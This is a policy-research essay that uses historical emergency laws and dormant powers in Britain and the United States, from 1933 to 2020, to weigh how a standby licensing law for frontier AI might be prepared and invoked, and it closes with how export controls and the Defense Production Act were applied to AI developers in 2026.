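The bill passed that quickly because the government had settled most of the arguments beforehand. Ministers had agreed the timetable with the opposition leaders and, at their request, limited the act to one year unless both Houses extended it. Hoare had met trade union representatives the day before and promised not to use the act in industrial disputes. He also promised not to censor the press at home unless war came. A Liberal member told the House that his party would normally have moved amendments but would accept these assurances instead. Another, Sir Richard Acland, complained that the time limit should have been in the bill from the start. His complaint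 was fair, because officials had spent fifteen years preparing the law and had left out an obvious safeguard.

Parliament voted no faster with a prepared text than it had in 1914 without one. But preparation let the government get its powers ten days before war began instead of four days after. It also gave ministers detailed regulations to issue, which would have been very hard to write in a week.

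The main act could be short because it left the details to those regulations. It could not authorise taxes or general spending, and ministers thought it wiser to put some other matters, such as military conscription, to Parliament separately. The government therefore asked for some sixty more statutes in the opening weeks of the war. Hansard lists sixteen bills that the Lords agreed to without amendment on 1 September alone. Many of these must have come from the stock of drafts, though the official history does not match the bills to the drafts.

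Even so, there were gaps. A delay in imposing controls on moving money abroad may have cost about £200 million. The planners had also wanted ministers to take a last look at the power to detain people on suspicion, but nobody found the time in the rush of August, and the power became law as Regulation 18B without that review.

A second government can also use a finished text. Australia had adapted Britain's drafts and kept its versions ready in Canberra. On 24 August, the day Britain's act passed, Australia's defence committee recommended approving them immediately, according to Historic Hansard (1939).

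### The United States, March 1933

In February 1933 a run on Detroit's banks led the governor of Michigan to close every bank in the state, and frightened depositors elsewhere began withdrawing their money. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) reports that the public's cash holdings grew by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 percent, in the month ending 8 March.

A president who wanted to stop the run by closing all the banks had one old law to use, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Francis Awalt was then acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official in charge of national banks. In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt 1969), he recalls that a Federal Reserve lawyer had added wording to the act in 1918 with a future ban on gold exports in mind. He says that a member of the Federal Reserve Board asked in June 1932 for a memorandum on whether the wording would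 work, and that the board's chairman suggested answering orally because President Hoover was so jittery that he might use the power if he saw it on paper.

When the crisis came, Hoover did not use it. His Attorney General thought the authority was "a mere shoe string". Hoover would close the banks only if Franklin Roosevelt, the president-elect, agreed and promised to call Congress to pass a proper law. Roosevelt refused to take any responsibility before his inauguration on 4 March. On 3 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost over $200 million in gold.

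Roosevelt closed the banks by proclamation soon after taking office (on 5 March according to Silber, 6 March according to Awalt). On 9 March Congress received the Emergency Banking Act and passed it that evening. Many members had no chance to read it, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The act's first title dealt with the doubts about Roosevelt's authority by approving what he had already done under the 1917 act.

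Federal Reserve History credits Hoover's Treasury staff with preparing the new law, but according to Awalt's more detailed account, only two of its five titles existed before the crisis. One, which Awalt had kept locked in his office as a draft, let the government reorganise a failed bank even if a small minority of its creditors objected. The other let banks raise money by selling preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

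The preferred stock draft shows that a text can achieve little by itself. A banker and former congressman had suggested the idea to Hoover in March 1932. Awalt's predecessor objected that another law to help banks would alarm the public. Awalt had a bill drafted early in 1933, and Senator Carter Glass asked for a copy but never introduced it. A few weeks later, Congress passed the bill within hours, along with a new provision that let a government lending agency buy the stock.

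Officials wrote the most urgent part of the act after the banks had closed. Hoover's Treasury Secretary, Ogden Mills, dictated an outline on the afternoon of 4 March, his last day in office. By 2.30 a.m. on 7 March he and a small group had a definite plan for sorting the banks and supplying the sound ones with currency. Lawyers then turned it into a bill. Awalt's locked-up drafts may have saved a few days of work, but officials wrote the core of the law from scratch in five days.

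The Treasury began licensing banks to reopen on 13 March, four days after the act passed. It could move that quickly because examiners already inspected most national banks twice a year. Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief examiners overnight and asked them to sort every national bank into groups by six the next evening. The decisions were still rough. A historian whom Silber cites found that officials had no standards for judging which banks should open. The head of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank held out against reopening the Bank of America until two in the morning, Washington time. When Roosevelt rehearsed a radio speech promising that only sound banks would open, Awalt began to warn him of possible exceptions, but Roosevelt cut him off.

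The public believed the promise and by the end of March had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn. Silber argues that people did so because the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in a reopened bank, so they would not lose their savings if a bank was licensed by mistake. An AI regulator would have no comparable way to make up for a mistaken approval.

### The United States, 1945–46

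The War Department had a bill to control atomic energy before the public knew that the atomic bomb existed. Two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote it with the Interim Committee, a secret group that Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired. They wanted to keep tight security and military control long after the war, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* show that the committee discussed general principles instead of reviewing the text line by line. The members decided, for example, to pay the commissioners a daily allowance but no salary.

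President Truman received the draft soon after Japan surrendered, and on 3 October 1945 he urged Congress to pass it quickly. It was called the May-Johnson bill, after its sponsors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, and the government's two leading science administrators testified that the new commission needed sweeping powers. On 9 October, the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, pressed the House committee to hurry (Truman Library caption, 1945).

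Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, while many other scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. The objectors organised, complaining mainly that the bill gave the military too much power over the technology's future. Congress came to agree, and eventually so did Truman, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

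Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December, after his committee had held daily hearings. His bill provided for full-time commissioners and put atomic weapons in civilian custody. Groves objected to both. On 1 February 1946 Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon that Congress should act on atomic energy "with utmost speed". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August, 302 days after he had asked for the first bill. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947.

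Congress spent 78 of those days on the War Department's prepared bill before McMahon offered his own. The earlier bill may still have helped, since McMahon also proposed a commission and had a detailed text to argue against. It is hard to say whether he would have finished sooner without it. The War Department's bill did not speed up the final law by much, and it gave opponents a specific proposal to organise against.

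This case is the closest of the four to licensing frontier AI. Congress was setting up a lasting regulator for a technology that few legislators understood, and the experts disagreed about who should control it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* begins by stating that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy. The scientists' revolt also resembles the safety advocates' recent attack on Anthropic's leaked draft.

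But there are two large differences. First, the government owned the entire industry in 1946, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Frontier AI developers are private companies with money to lobby, so a licensing bill would probably face better-funded opposition. Second, the Army kept guarding the laboratories and the bombs while Congress argued in 1946. If Congress argued about an AI bill for ten months, developers could keep releasing new models without a licence.

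### The United States, 2008

In early 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff what the government could do if the financial crisis got much worse. Two of them, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo and called it "Break the Glass", after a fire alarm. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes them taking it to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, in April. The memo offered four options:

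- buy the banks' bad mortgage assets
- insure those assets
- buy shares in the banks themselves
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

The plan did not include a bill. It envisaged a $500 billion fund, which only Congress could provide, and Swagel (2009) writes that in April it was "unimaginable" that Congress would agree. In *Recapitalizing the Banking System*, three other Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), give a further reason for not asking, which is that a refusal might have caused the collapse they were trying to prevent.

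Swagel also thought that if Congress had created such a fund, the Treasury would have had to use it at once. A fund like that is hard to keep in reserve, because investors would take the request for it as a sign that the government expects a crash. AI licensing has less of this problem. Developers might hurry to release models before a licence applied to them, but asking for a licensing law would not by itself make any model more dangerous.

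Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September. Three days later Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the economy was in severe danger. Swagel says the Treasury sent its proposal on 20 September, while Jester and colleagues say it did so on the 18th. The three-page proposal asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

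That clause caused an uproar, and Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and reviews by its own auditors. Party leaders agreed on a longer bill on 27 September, but two days later the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day.

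The Treasury had told Congress that it would use the money to buy mortgage assets through auctions, but it would have had to price more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage-backed security. It could not have held even a small first auction before December. As markets kept falling, Paulson decided to buy shares in the banks instead. The act allowed this because it defined "troubled assets" to include any financial instrument that he, after consulting Bernanke, thought it necessary to buy for the sake of stability.

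Treasury staff had considered buying shares since the spring, but they worked out most of the terms in four days, from 9 to 13 October. Nine large banks accepted on the 13th. Paulson formally gave up on the auctions on 12 November. By late January the Treasury had invested $194 billion in 317 institutions. In April 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

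Swagel insists that Paulson had not planned the switch, but says that a proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. The broad definition therefore saved the rescue, but it also meant that members got a different policy from the one they had voted for. Copying such a definition in an AI licensing bill would be risky, because a court that expects Congress to authorise licensing explicitly would be unlikely to find that authority in a catch-all clause.

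An earlier law from the same summer had more of its content ready. On 13 July Paulson asked Congress for stronger powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, including some the administration had wanted for years. Congress granted them in 17 days. The companies' regulator took control of both on 7 September, much sooner than expected when the bill passed.

### The four cases compared

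| | Britain 1939 | US 1933 | US 1945–46 | US 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready beforehand | Full bill, regulations and about 40 other drafts | An old statute and two of five titles | Full bill | Memo with four options |
| Drafting | 1924 to 1939 | Two titles in earlier months; the rest 4–9 March | Before August 1945; replacement that autumn | Memo March–April; bill in September |
| Reached the legislature | 24 August | 9 March | 3 October 1945; replacement 20 December | 20 September |
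| Became law | 24 August | 9 March | Prepared bill never; replacement 1 August 1946 | 3 October |
| Time in the legislature | Under a day | Under a day | 302 days for both bills | 13 days |
| First main use | Within days | 13 March | January 1947 | 13 October |
| What still took time | About 60 more statutes; some regulations | Sorting banks, reorganising weak ones | Agreeing on civilian control | Winning votes; designing the purchases |

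The table contains only two complete bills, and one of them failed. The other two laws passed quickly even though officials wrote most of the text during the crisis. Once leaders wanted a law, drafting took about five days in 1933 and even less in 2008, so a ready text could have saved only about that much time. In 1945 no drafting time was needed, but the law took longer than any of the others.

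A licensing law for frontier AI would take longer to draft than a three-page request for money, and writing one in a weekend would invite mistakes like the ban on court review, which caused delays in Congress. A draft that a committee has already shown to its critics should pass with fewer changes, even if having it ready saves only a few weeks of writing.

### Why the atomic energy bill failed

Officials drafted in private in all four cases, so secrecy alone cannot explain the failure. The cases differed in whom officials consulted before asking for votes. In 1939 the opposition and the unions won concessions before the debate started. In 1933 officials from both administrations worked in the same rooms, and the chief banking legislators from each chamber attended the main conference on 5 March. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb had no part in drafting the May-Johnson bill, and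 they were the critics Congress was most likely to believe. The 2008 rescue falls in between, because Paulson briefed party leaders but had not won over ordinary members. He lost the first vote.

A permanent law might also deserve a longer debate than a temporary one. Britain's act lasted a year, and the Treasury's first proposal in 2008 would have lasted two years. But Congress passed lasting changes to banking law in a few hours in 1933, and Parliament was sometimes slow with temporary measures. In May 1940 Parliament took one day to give the government power over everyone's labour and property. But two months later, with Britain expecting invasion, it spent five days debating a bill for special criminal courts in war zones.

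The best explanation for the failure is that the emergency had passed. By October 1945 the war was over, and another month of debate did little harm. In 1933 and 2008 legislators could see the harm from delay every day, and after the stock market fell on 29 September 2008, the House passed a bill that many of its supporters disliked. Truman could tell Congress that atomic energy was urgent, but no comparable deadline forced it to choose. Party control does not explain the difference, since Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 1945, as they had in March 1933.

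Four cases cannot settle this, because they differ in all of these ways at once. But if the explanation is right, the main benefit of a ready AI bill would be that legislators could vote on it while they are still willing to, which may not be for long. If a committee starts drafting after an incident, legislators could lose interest before it finishes, and its bill would then face the kind of debate that Congress held in 1946. With a finished text, the committee could ask for a vote in the first week, as Awalt's colleagues did with a draft that a senator had ignored that winter.

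A narrow, temporary law has a better chance of passing in that first week than a permanent one. Congress might grant a one-year power to hold back dangerous models, much as it passed the 1933 act. A permanent licensing authority would raise the same questions about control that delayed the Atomic Energy Commission. The temporary law could keep dangerous models off the market while Congress debated a complete licensing system.

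### Drafts that nobody used

All four cases are well known because of a crisis or a political fight. A draft bill that is never used and is later thrown away leaves almost no record. If the bank run had eased in February 1933, the preferred stock draft would probably survive only as a letter in Senator Glass's papers, and nobody would count it as a ready text that failed.

This makes preparation look more successful than it is. Three of the four efforts here led to the intended law, or something close to it. If there were also sixteen forgotten drafts that no legislature took up, the success rate would be three in twenty, or 15 percent, instead of 75 percent. Sixteen is a made-up number, and the true one could be much higher.

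The bias most affects estimates of how likely anyone is to use a standby bill. It has less effect on estimates of how fast a bill moves once leaders want it, because drafts that nobody introduced have no passage time to measure. It still affects those estimates somewhat, because historians remember laws that passed overnight better than emergencies in which a legislature argued until the danger was over.

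The Center for AI Policy's 2024 licensing bill is already an unused draft in AI policy. Outsiders know about it only because the group published it, and committee offices and company legal departments may hold others. A historian could better estimate how often ready drafts become law by using Britain's war legislation files, which survive for 1924 to 1939, to count how many of the forty extra drafts were enacted.

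## Do dormant powers work when they are activated?

A dormant power avoids the vote that took Congress ten months in the atomic energy case, but an official still has to invoke it and someone has to carry it out. President Richard Nixon used one in August 1971 to stop companies from raising prices, and the ban took effect the day he announced it. A commission took over in November to approve price rises company by company, but less than four weeks before it opened, it still had no staff.

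### The 1970 act and the price freeze

Congress passed the Economic Stabilization Act in August 1970 as part of a bill renewing the Defense Production Act. It fills about a page of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-379* (1970). The president could issue whatever orders he thought appropriate to stabilise prices, rents, wages and salaries, but could not push them below their levels of 25 May 1970. He did not have to find that an emergency existed. A court upheld this very broad grant of power in *Amalgamated Meat Cutters v. Connally*. The act provided for fines and injunctions but created no agency and authorised no money.

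Nixon did not want the power to control prices. In his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (1970), he wrote that he would have refused to sign if the Act had not needed renewing, and that he had already said he did not intend to use price controls. He added that if Congress thought controls were necessary, it should impose them itself, which the House had just voted 270 to 11 against doing. A dormant power lets legislators respond to a public worry while leaving the unpopular decision to someone else. This makes it easier to pass, and may be why nobody provided a staff to administer price controls.

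The power would have expired on 28 February 1971, but Congress extended it three times. The second extension, *Public Law 92-8* (1971), took effect on the day the power was due to lapse and lasted only two months. The third, *Public Law 92-15* (1971), extended the power until April 1972 and added the act's only activation test, which required the president to find that an industry's prices or wages had risen far faster than those in the rest of the economy before controlling that industry alone. A general freeze required no such finding, so it became easier to impose than controls on a single industry.

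On 15 August 1971 Nixon froze nearly all prices, rents and wages for 90 days. *Executive Order 11615* (1971) barred anyone from charging more than the highest price at which they had done a substantial amount of business in the previous 30 days. It exempted raw farm products.

*Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* (1972), the administration's own account in the Economic Report of the President, says officials did little planning beforehand and set up no organisation, because any sign of preparation might have given the freeze away. Nixon gave the job to the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which had about 300 employees and normally dealt with hurricanes and earthquakes. Time described the office as "decidedly unprepared" and reported that its director was on his ranch near Denver when the White House called.

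The freeze worked anyway, at least for its 90 days. About 2,500 tax officials helped to run it, and more than 90 percent of the businesses they spot-checked were complying. Only eight cases had reached court when it ended. The annual rate of consumer price inflation fell from 4 percent to 1.7 percent. The government was assessing its own programme, but the Labor Department's figures support its assessment. Of 120,000 consumer items compared in October and November, 86 percent had not changed in price.

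### Why approvals took longer

To enforce the freeze, an inspector only had to compare a seller's new price with the old one in the seller's own records. Officials did not have to decide what a fair price was.

The Economic Report gives another reason for starting with a freeze. Any more complicated system takes time to design, staff and explain, and companies would have used that time to raise prices before it began. The freeze removed that opportunity and gave officials three months to build a more flexible system.

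It also spared them from weighing individual hardship. The Cost of Living Council, a group of cabinet members and senior officials who set policy for the freeze, considered nearly 6,000 requests for exemptions and exceptions and granted five individual exemptions. Tenants who had signed leases with a rent increase did not have to pay it, and workers lost pay rises their unions had already negotiated. Officials thought people could endure this for 90 days but not indefinitely.

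Nixon had already tried case-by-case approval on a small scale. In March 1971 he used the act to make a 12-member committee review new union contracts in construction. A backlog quickly built up, and the committee was still clearing old cases in late December. It eventually reviewed more than 1,500 agreements and sent back over a fifth of them.

On 7 October, with 37 days of the freeze left, Nixon announced that once it ended, about 1,500 companies with annual sales of at least $100 million would need approval from a new Price Commission before raising prices. A separate Pay Board would rule on the largest wage settlements. The commission's chairman, business school dean C. Jackson Grayson, arrived in Washington on 20 October. Time reported that he found no staff or permanent office, and had to telephone the Civil Service Commission to ask how to hire people.

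The new system started on time on 14 November, and within four days the commission approved a 2.5 percent price rise for American Motors. This first decision came about three months after the freeze began.

It is harder to say whether that decision was sound. In the Joint Economic Committee's *Phase II of the President's New Economic Program* (1972), a record of hearings that November, Grayson said the commission had relied on data that American Motors supplied. He wanted Congress to let the commission subpoena company records. He also wanted an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, because hearings on companies' requests could slow the economy. Congress had extended the 1970 act three times without dealing with either problem.

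The commission was still working out its criteria too. Companies could pass on higher costs only after subtracting their productivity gains, but Grayson guessed that between a quarter and a half of the largest companies had no measure of their productivity. City Journal's *Confessions of a Price Controller Revisited*, a free-market magazine's article on Grayson's memoir, describes the commissioners arguing hours before their first big announcement about whether 2.5 percent was a limit for each company or a target for the whole economy. They also printed 100,000 application forms, then threw them away to change one line.

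By early January about 1,075 companies had filed 3,460 notices of price increases. The commission had approved requests from 335 companies and refused 27. The Pay Board had decided 16 of its 114 applications. By then the commission had about 500 staff and the board 75, and about 3,000 people in local tax offices were helping to administer and enforce the rules.

Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearings, pointed out that the public had been able to help enforce the freeze because any price increase broke the rules. Under the new system, even a 20 percent increase might be legal, and shoppers could not tell whether it was.

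Emergency orders and licences for AI models differ in much the same way. An inspector can easily see whether a suspended model is still available, but a licensing official has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

A dormant AI statute could follow the sequence of Nixon's 1971 wage and price controls, which began with a 90-day freeze. Once an official invoked it, the statute would ban new frontier releases for 90 days and start licensing on day 91, so developers could not rush out models before they needed a licence. But Nixon could borrow thousands of tax officials who already knew how to read a company's accounts, and no department has thousands of people who can evaluate a frontier model. If the licensing authority was not ready on day 91, the government would have to extend the ban or allow releases without examining the models.

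An extension is quite likely, judging by price controls. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists three further phases after the freeze, and the last controls did not end until April 1974. Prices then rose quickly, undoing most or all of the controls' effect.

### The better-prepared version that Congress rejected

In February 1953 Senator Homer Capehart proposed a standby price-control law under which officials would draft simpler regulations, work out procedures and keep lists of qualified people while the controls were dormant. He later replaced this bill with a much slimmer one that only authorised a 90-day freeze, according to *Stabilization Planning Under the National Security Act*, by the former price-control officials Durham and Caplan. The Senate passed the slimmer bill after adding a condition that Congress must first declare war or authorise the freeze. A House committee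 then rejected it, asserting that Congress could pass controls swiftly in an emergency.

The government's mobilisation office kept drafts of a 90-day freeze bill and a general freeze regulation anyway, but it did much less work on what would follow a freeze and had too little money to plan an effective network of local offices. Eighteen years later, Grayson's commission and its partners had to improvise both.

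Durham and Caplan also describe a dormant power that officials used too late. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Congress insisted on giving the president authority over prices and wages. Prices rose very fast in the second half of that year, but the administration was unwilling to use the authority until January 1951, so having the law ready saved no time.

### Petrol rationing plans

The US government printed petrol ration coupons in 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, but never used them. In 1975 Congress ordered the executive branch to prepare a standby rationing plan for the next shortage. The plan was due by June 1976, according to GAO testimony, but President Jimmy Carter did not send it to Congress until 1 March 1979. Officials had by then considered more than 1,100 public comments, according to his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Plan* (1979).

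GAO told Congress that the Department of Energy had no plan it could implement quickly. The Senate approved Carter's gasoline rationing plan in May 1979. In his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* (1979), Carter urged the House to put the national interest above "narrower interests", but the House rejected the plan.

Congress then made the next plan easier to approve. Under the *Emergency Energy Conservation Act of 1979*, which became law that November, a plan would go on standby unless Congress enacted a resolution against it within 30 days, and the president could veto that resolution. In July 1980 a House committee rejected a move to block the new plan by 22 votes to 20, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). The plan then went on standby.

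The U.S. Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) was hard to activate. The president generally had to find a 20 percent shortage of petrol, diesel and similar fuels, lasting at least 30 days, that other emergency powers could not manage. Iran had supplied only 4 to 5 percent of US oil before Carter banned Iranian imports in 1979, so losing all of that supply would not by itself have caused a shortage close to 20 percent.

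Approval did not make the plan ready to use. It warned that the department would need several months of "pre-implementation" work first, including further rules with public comment. The drafters had left details open because the plan might wait for years and had to suit many kinds of shortage. To run it, the government would have needed:

- an up-to-date list of vehicle owners, with a quick way to record sales
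- records of how much petrol each business had used, because businesses would receive extra rations
- banks that could hold and transfer ration rights
- state offices and local boards to hear hardship cases

Standby powers can go out of date or cost money even if nobody uses them. A U.S. Department of Energy paper shows that officials planned to register businesses in advance, but only during the pre-implementation period. At hearings in 1980, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power noted that the authority to ration might expire before the department could finish implementing the rationing plan.

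In 1981 GAO's *The United States Remains Unprepared For Oil Import Disruptions* called the government "almost totally unprepared", although the rationing plan had been on standby for months. A year later, GAO (1982) found that the Department of Energy had completed no response plans since then and was proposing to cut or end much of its planning. GAO wrote that contingency programmes have to be fully developed and tested before anyone can use them quickly.

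An AI licensing authority would maintain a much shorter list than a register of car owners, because few developers train frontier models. But its tests would go out of date much faster than the register would.

### Britain in 2020

British ministers had three legal routes to a lockdown in March 2020, according to *Civil Contingencies Act*, a post by the legal blogger ObiterJ (2020). They could ask Parliament for a new act, make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, or make health regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. For England they chose the 1984 act. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March, and the regulations came into force on 26 March.

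Ministers could act that fast because Parliament had updated the 1984 act in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, to let them make urgent regulations before it voted on them. Like Nixon's freeze, the lockdown mostly banned activities, so the police could enforce it and the government could start it without a new agency. The Court of Appeal later rejected an argument that the act did not allow a national lockdown.

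Ministers also wanted powers that the 1984 act did not contain, and they already had a draft bill for this. In October 2016 the government rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved more than 950 people, and officials then wrote a Pandemic Influenza Bill. A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes this draft as the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, and a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2020) says it allowed officials to tailor proposals rapidly. The Coronavirus Bill reached Parliament on 19 March and became law on 25 March. According to Sinclair, the act has 102 sections and 29 schedules. Officials could hardly have written that much from scratch in the few weeks available, so having a draft probably mattered more than it did in the US banking crisis of 1933.

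The Coronavirus Act gave Scotland and Northern Ireland the power to make regulations, postponed local elections and created a legal basis for the furlough scheme, which eventually funded 11 million jobs. Professor King, a legal scholar, listed these effects in evidence to the UK Parliament.

Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 during the Covid-19 pandemic, although Parliament had passed it to deal with national emergencies and its definition of an emergency was wide enough to cover a pandemic. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2020) notes that Britain has had a general framework for emergency powers since 1920, so one already existed when Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act.

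The 2004 act's safeguards largely explain why ministers avoided it. Ministers could use it only if existing law was too slow or not effective enough, but the 1984 act was available and Parliament could still pass a bill. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the virus early enough that it might not count as an emergency under the act. Regulations under the act also lapse after about a month unless ministers remake them. King thought it would have been untenable to renew the Scottish and Northern Irish powers that often. The first draft of the Coronavirus Bill would have kept those powers in force for two years.

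Some lawyers object to this choice. Blick and Walker argue in the Law Society Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* that the 2004 act already offered every power ministers could need and vital oversight by the courts and Parliament. Moosavian and colleagues say the act is the most suitable emergency law but the least used, for reasons that "should not be tolerated". The critics have a good case on scrutiny, but ministers with several lawful routes will probably prefer the one that makes them return to Parliament least often.

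A US Commerce Secretary in a hurry would have the same reason to prefer export controls to a dormant licensing power with strict safeguards.

### The Selective Service System

The Selective Service System, the US agency that would run a military draft, has the opposite problem from Nixon's in 1971. It has an office, a budget and a database of names, but it cannot draft anyone until Congress and the president enact a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2020) puts its budget at about $26 million a year and its database at about 78 million records.

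The Selective Service System's official target is to deliver the first draftees 193 days after mobilisation. In the late 1970s the Defense Department wanted 100,000 people within 60 days, but the agency thought it would need 125 days, according to GAO's *What Are the Capabilities of the Selective Service System?*. The administration had meanwhile cut the agency's budget request from $15.4 million to about $9.5 million. In October 1978 the agency joined a Defense Department mobilisation exercise for the first time, but GAO found that it had rehearsed the 125-day procedure, not the 60-day one.

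Auditors have since reached different conclusions about the 193 days. According to GAO's *Selective Service*, the agency's plans in 1997 showed that it could meet the target. GAO also examined two cheaper forms of standby. Agency officials thought neither could meet the target, because the agency would have to restart registration after mobilisation began.

By 2012 the agency had about 130 full-time civilians and 175 part-time reserve officers. GAO now estimated that the first draftees would take 285 days to arrive, about three months longer than the target (Government Executive, 2012). Officials told GAO that they could not meet the requirement with their existing resources without making the draft less fair. But the Defense Department had not updated the requirement, so Congress could not tell whether the agency needed more money or was still needed. GAO's *National Security* recommended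 that the department review its requirement regularly.

The Selective Service System later became more confident. Its *Annual Report FY2019* (2020) declares the agency "fully capable" of its mission, though it concedes that years had passed since a full mobilisation exercise. The report describes a test of the draft lottery, early in the fiscal year that began in October 2017, and a later test of the system for sending induction notices. But the agency does not control the military stations that examine recruits. CNAS (2024), a Washington defence think tank, warned of backlogs at these stations, which might have to evaluate up to 500,000 conscripts within the 193 days.

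CAISI similarly has evaluators but no power to refuse a model. It too could pass its own rehearsal and still have to wait for others, such as an outside laboratory with a long queue for biological tests.

### Activation tests, staff and renewals

| Power | Condition for using it | People and procedures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price freeze, 1971 | None | Small emergency office; borrowed tax officials | In force the same day; most businesses complied |
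| US price approvals, 1971 | None | New commission and board; tax officials | First decision after about three months; backlog |
| US petrol rationing, 1980 | 20 percent shortage, with some exceptions | Unfinished rules; little funding | Never used; months of work remained |
| British health regulations, 2020 | Threat to public health | Existing police and health bodies | In force three days after the announcement |
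| British Civil Contingencies Act, 2020 | Existing law inadequate | Existing public services | Not used |
| US military draft | New act of Congress | Standing agency and database | Target 193 days; GAO estimate of 285 in 2012 |

Activation tests did not make powers faster to use. Nixon did not have to prove that any condition was met, so he could take the country by surprise. He could also impose controls on an entire peacetime economy, though he had called such controls fit only for an extreme emergency. The conditions in Britain's 2004 act were meant to restrain ministers, but they also encouraged ministers to use other laws that came with less scrutiny. A test reliably restrains officials only if they have no easier power to use instead.

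Having staff in place mattered much less for bans than for decisions on individual cases. An unprepared office ran the price freeze with borrowed inspectors, but the Price Commission needed hundreds of its own people and still had a backlog. Preparing a usable emergency order for AI would cost far less than preparing a licensing authority, which matters if Congress can afford only one.

Renewing a dormant power had different effects from renewing the measures under it. If Congress had let the 1970 act lapse that spring, Nixon would have had to ask for a freeze in August, and companies could have raised prices while Congress debated. Extending the act kept the power available, but it could have lapsed at each deadline. Having to renew measures every month helped deter British ministers from using the 2004 act, but a 90-day limit did not deter Nixon.

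None of the three extensions made the 1970 act easier to administer. For AI, Congress could require the licensing authority to rehearse a decision on a real model before each renewal vote, and have GAO report how long the rehearsal took.

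## How existing US statutes were used on AI models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using its model Fable 5. The department used export controls because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Several other old statutes, though not written for AI, also give the executive branch dormant powers over AI companies that it can use without a new vote in Congress.

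In its 2024 memorandum the Institute for Law & AI asked whether such statutes could support a full licensing system for frontier models. Its short answer was no, but it thought they could supply parts of one. These are the three laws it considered most useful:

| Law | What it permits | Finding it needs | Fit with AI models | Weakest legal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demanding information, putting government orders first, allocating goods and services | The step serves the "national defense" | Good for reports from developers, poor for approvals | No clear authority to compel vetting before release |
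| Export controls | Requiring a licence before software, goods or know-how reach foreigners | The item is on a control list, or the export risks a prohibited use | Good for unpublished models with foreign users | Free speech, and whether using a model online is an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Investigating, regulating or prohibiting dealings with foreigners | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Only foreign customers and foreign suppliers | Exemption for "informational materials" |

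### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has since widened the Act's definition of national defence several times. Under official guidance, terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics are now grounds for using some of the Act's powers.

The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Past administrations had mostly used it for one-off surveys of an industry (the last survey of AI was in 1994), so a continuing duty to report was unusual. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but the power remained, and a later president could bring the reports back without asking Congress.

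Another part of the act lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The memorandum describes two ways to turn these powers into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order companies that don't to do other work before developing frontier models. The memorandum calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

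The act also funds industrial projects once the president determines that the product is essential to national defence. Such determinations seem easy to make. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Trump made one for natural gas in April, and that the Energy Department relied on it in October to put $42 million into a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. An administration could attach safety conditions to money for AI projects, but a developer could avoid them by declining the money.

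In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act on Anthropic, though for nearly the opposite purpose to licensing. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or be compelled to supply its technology.

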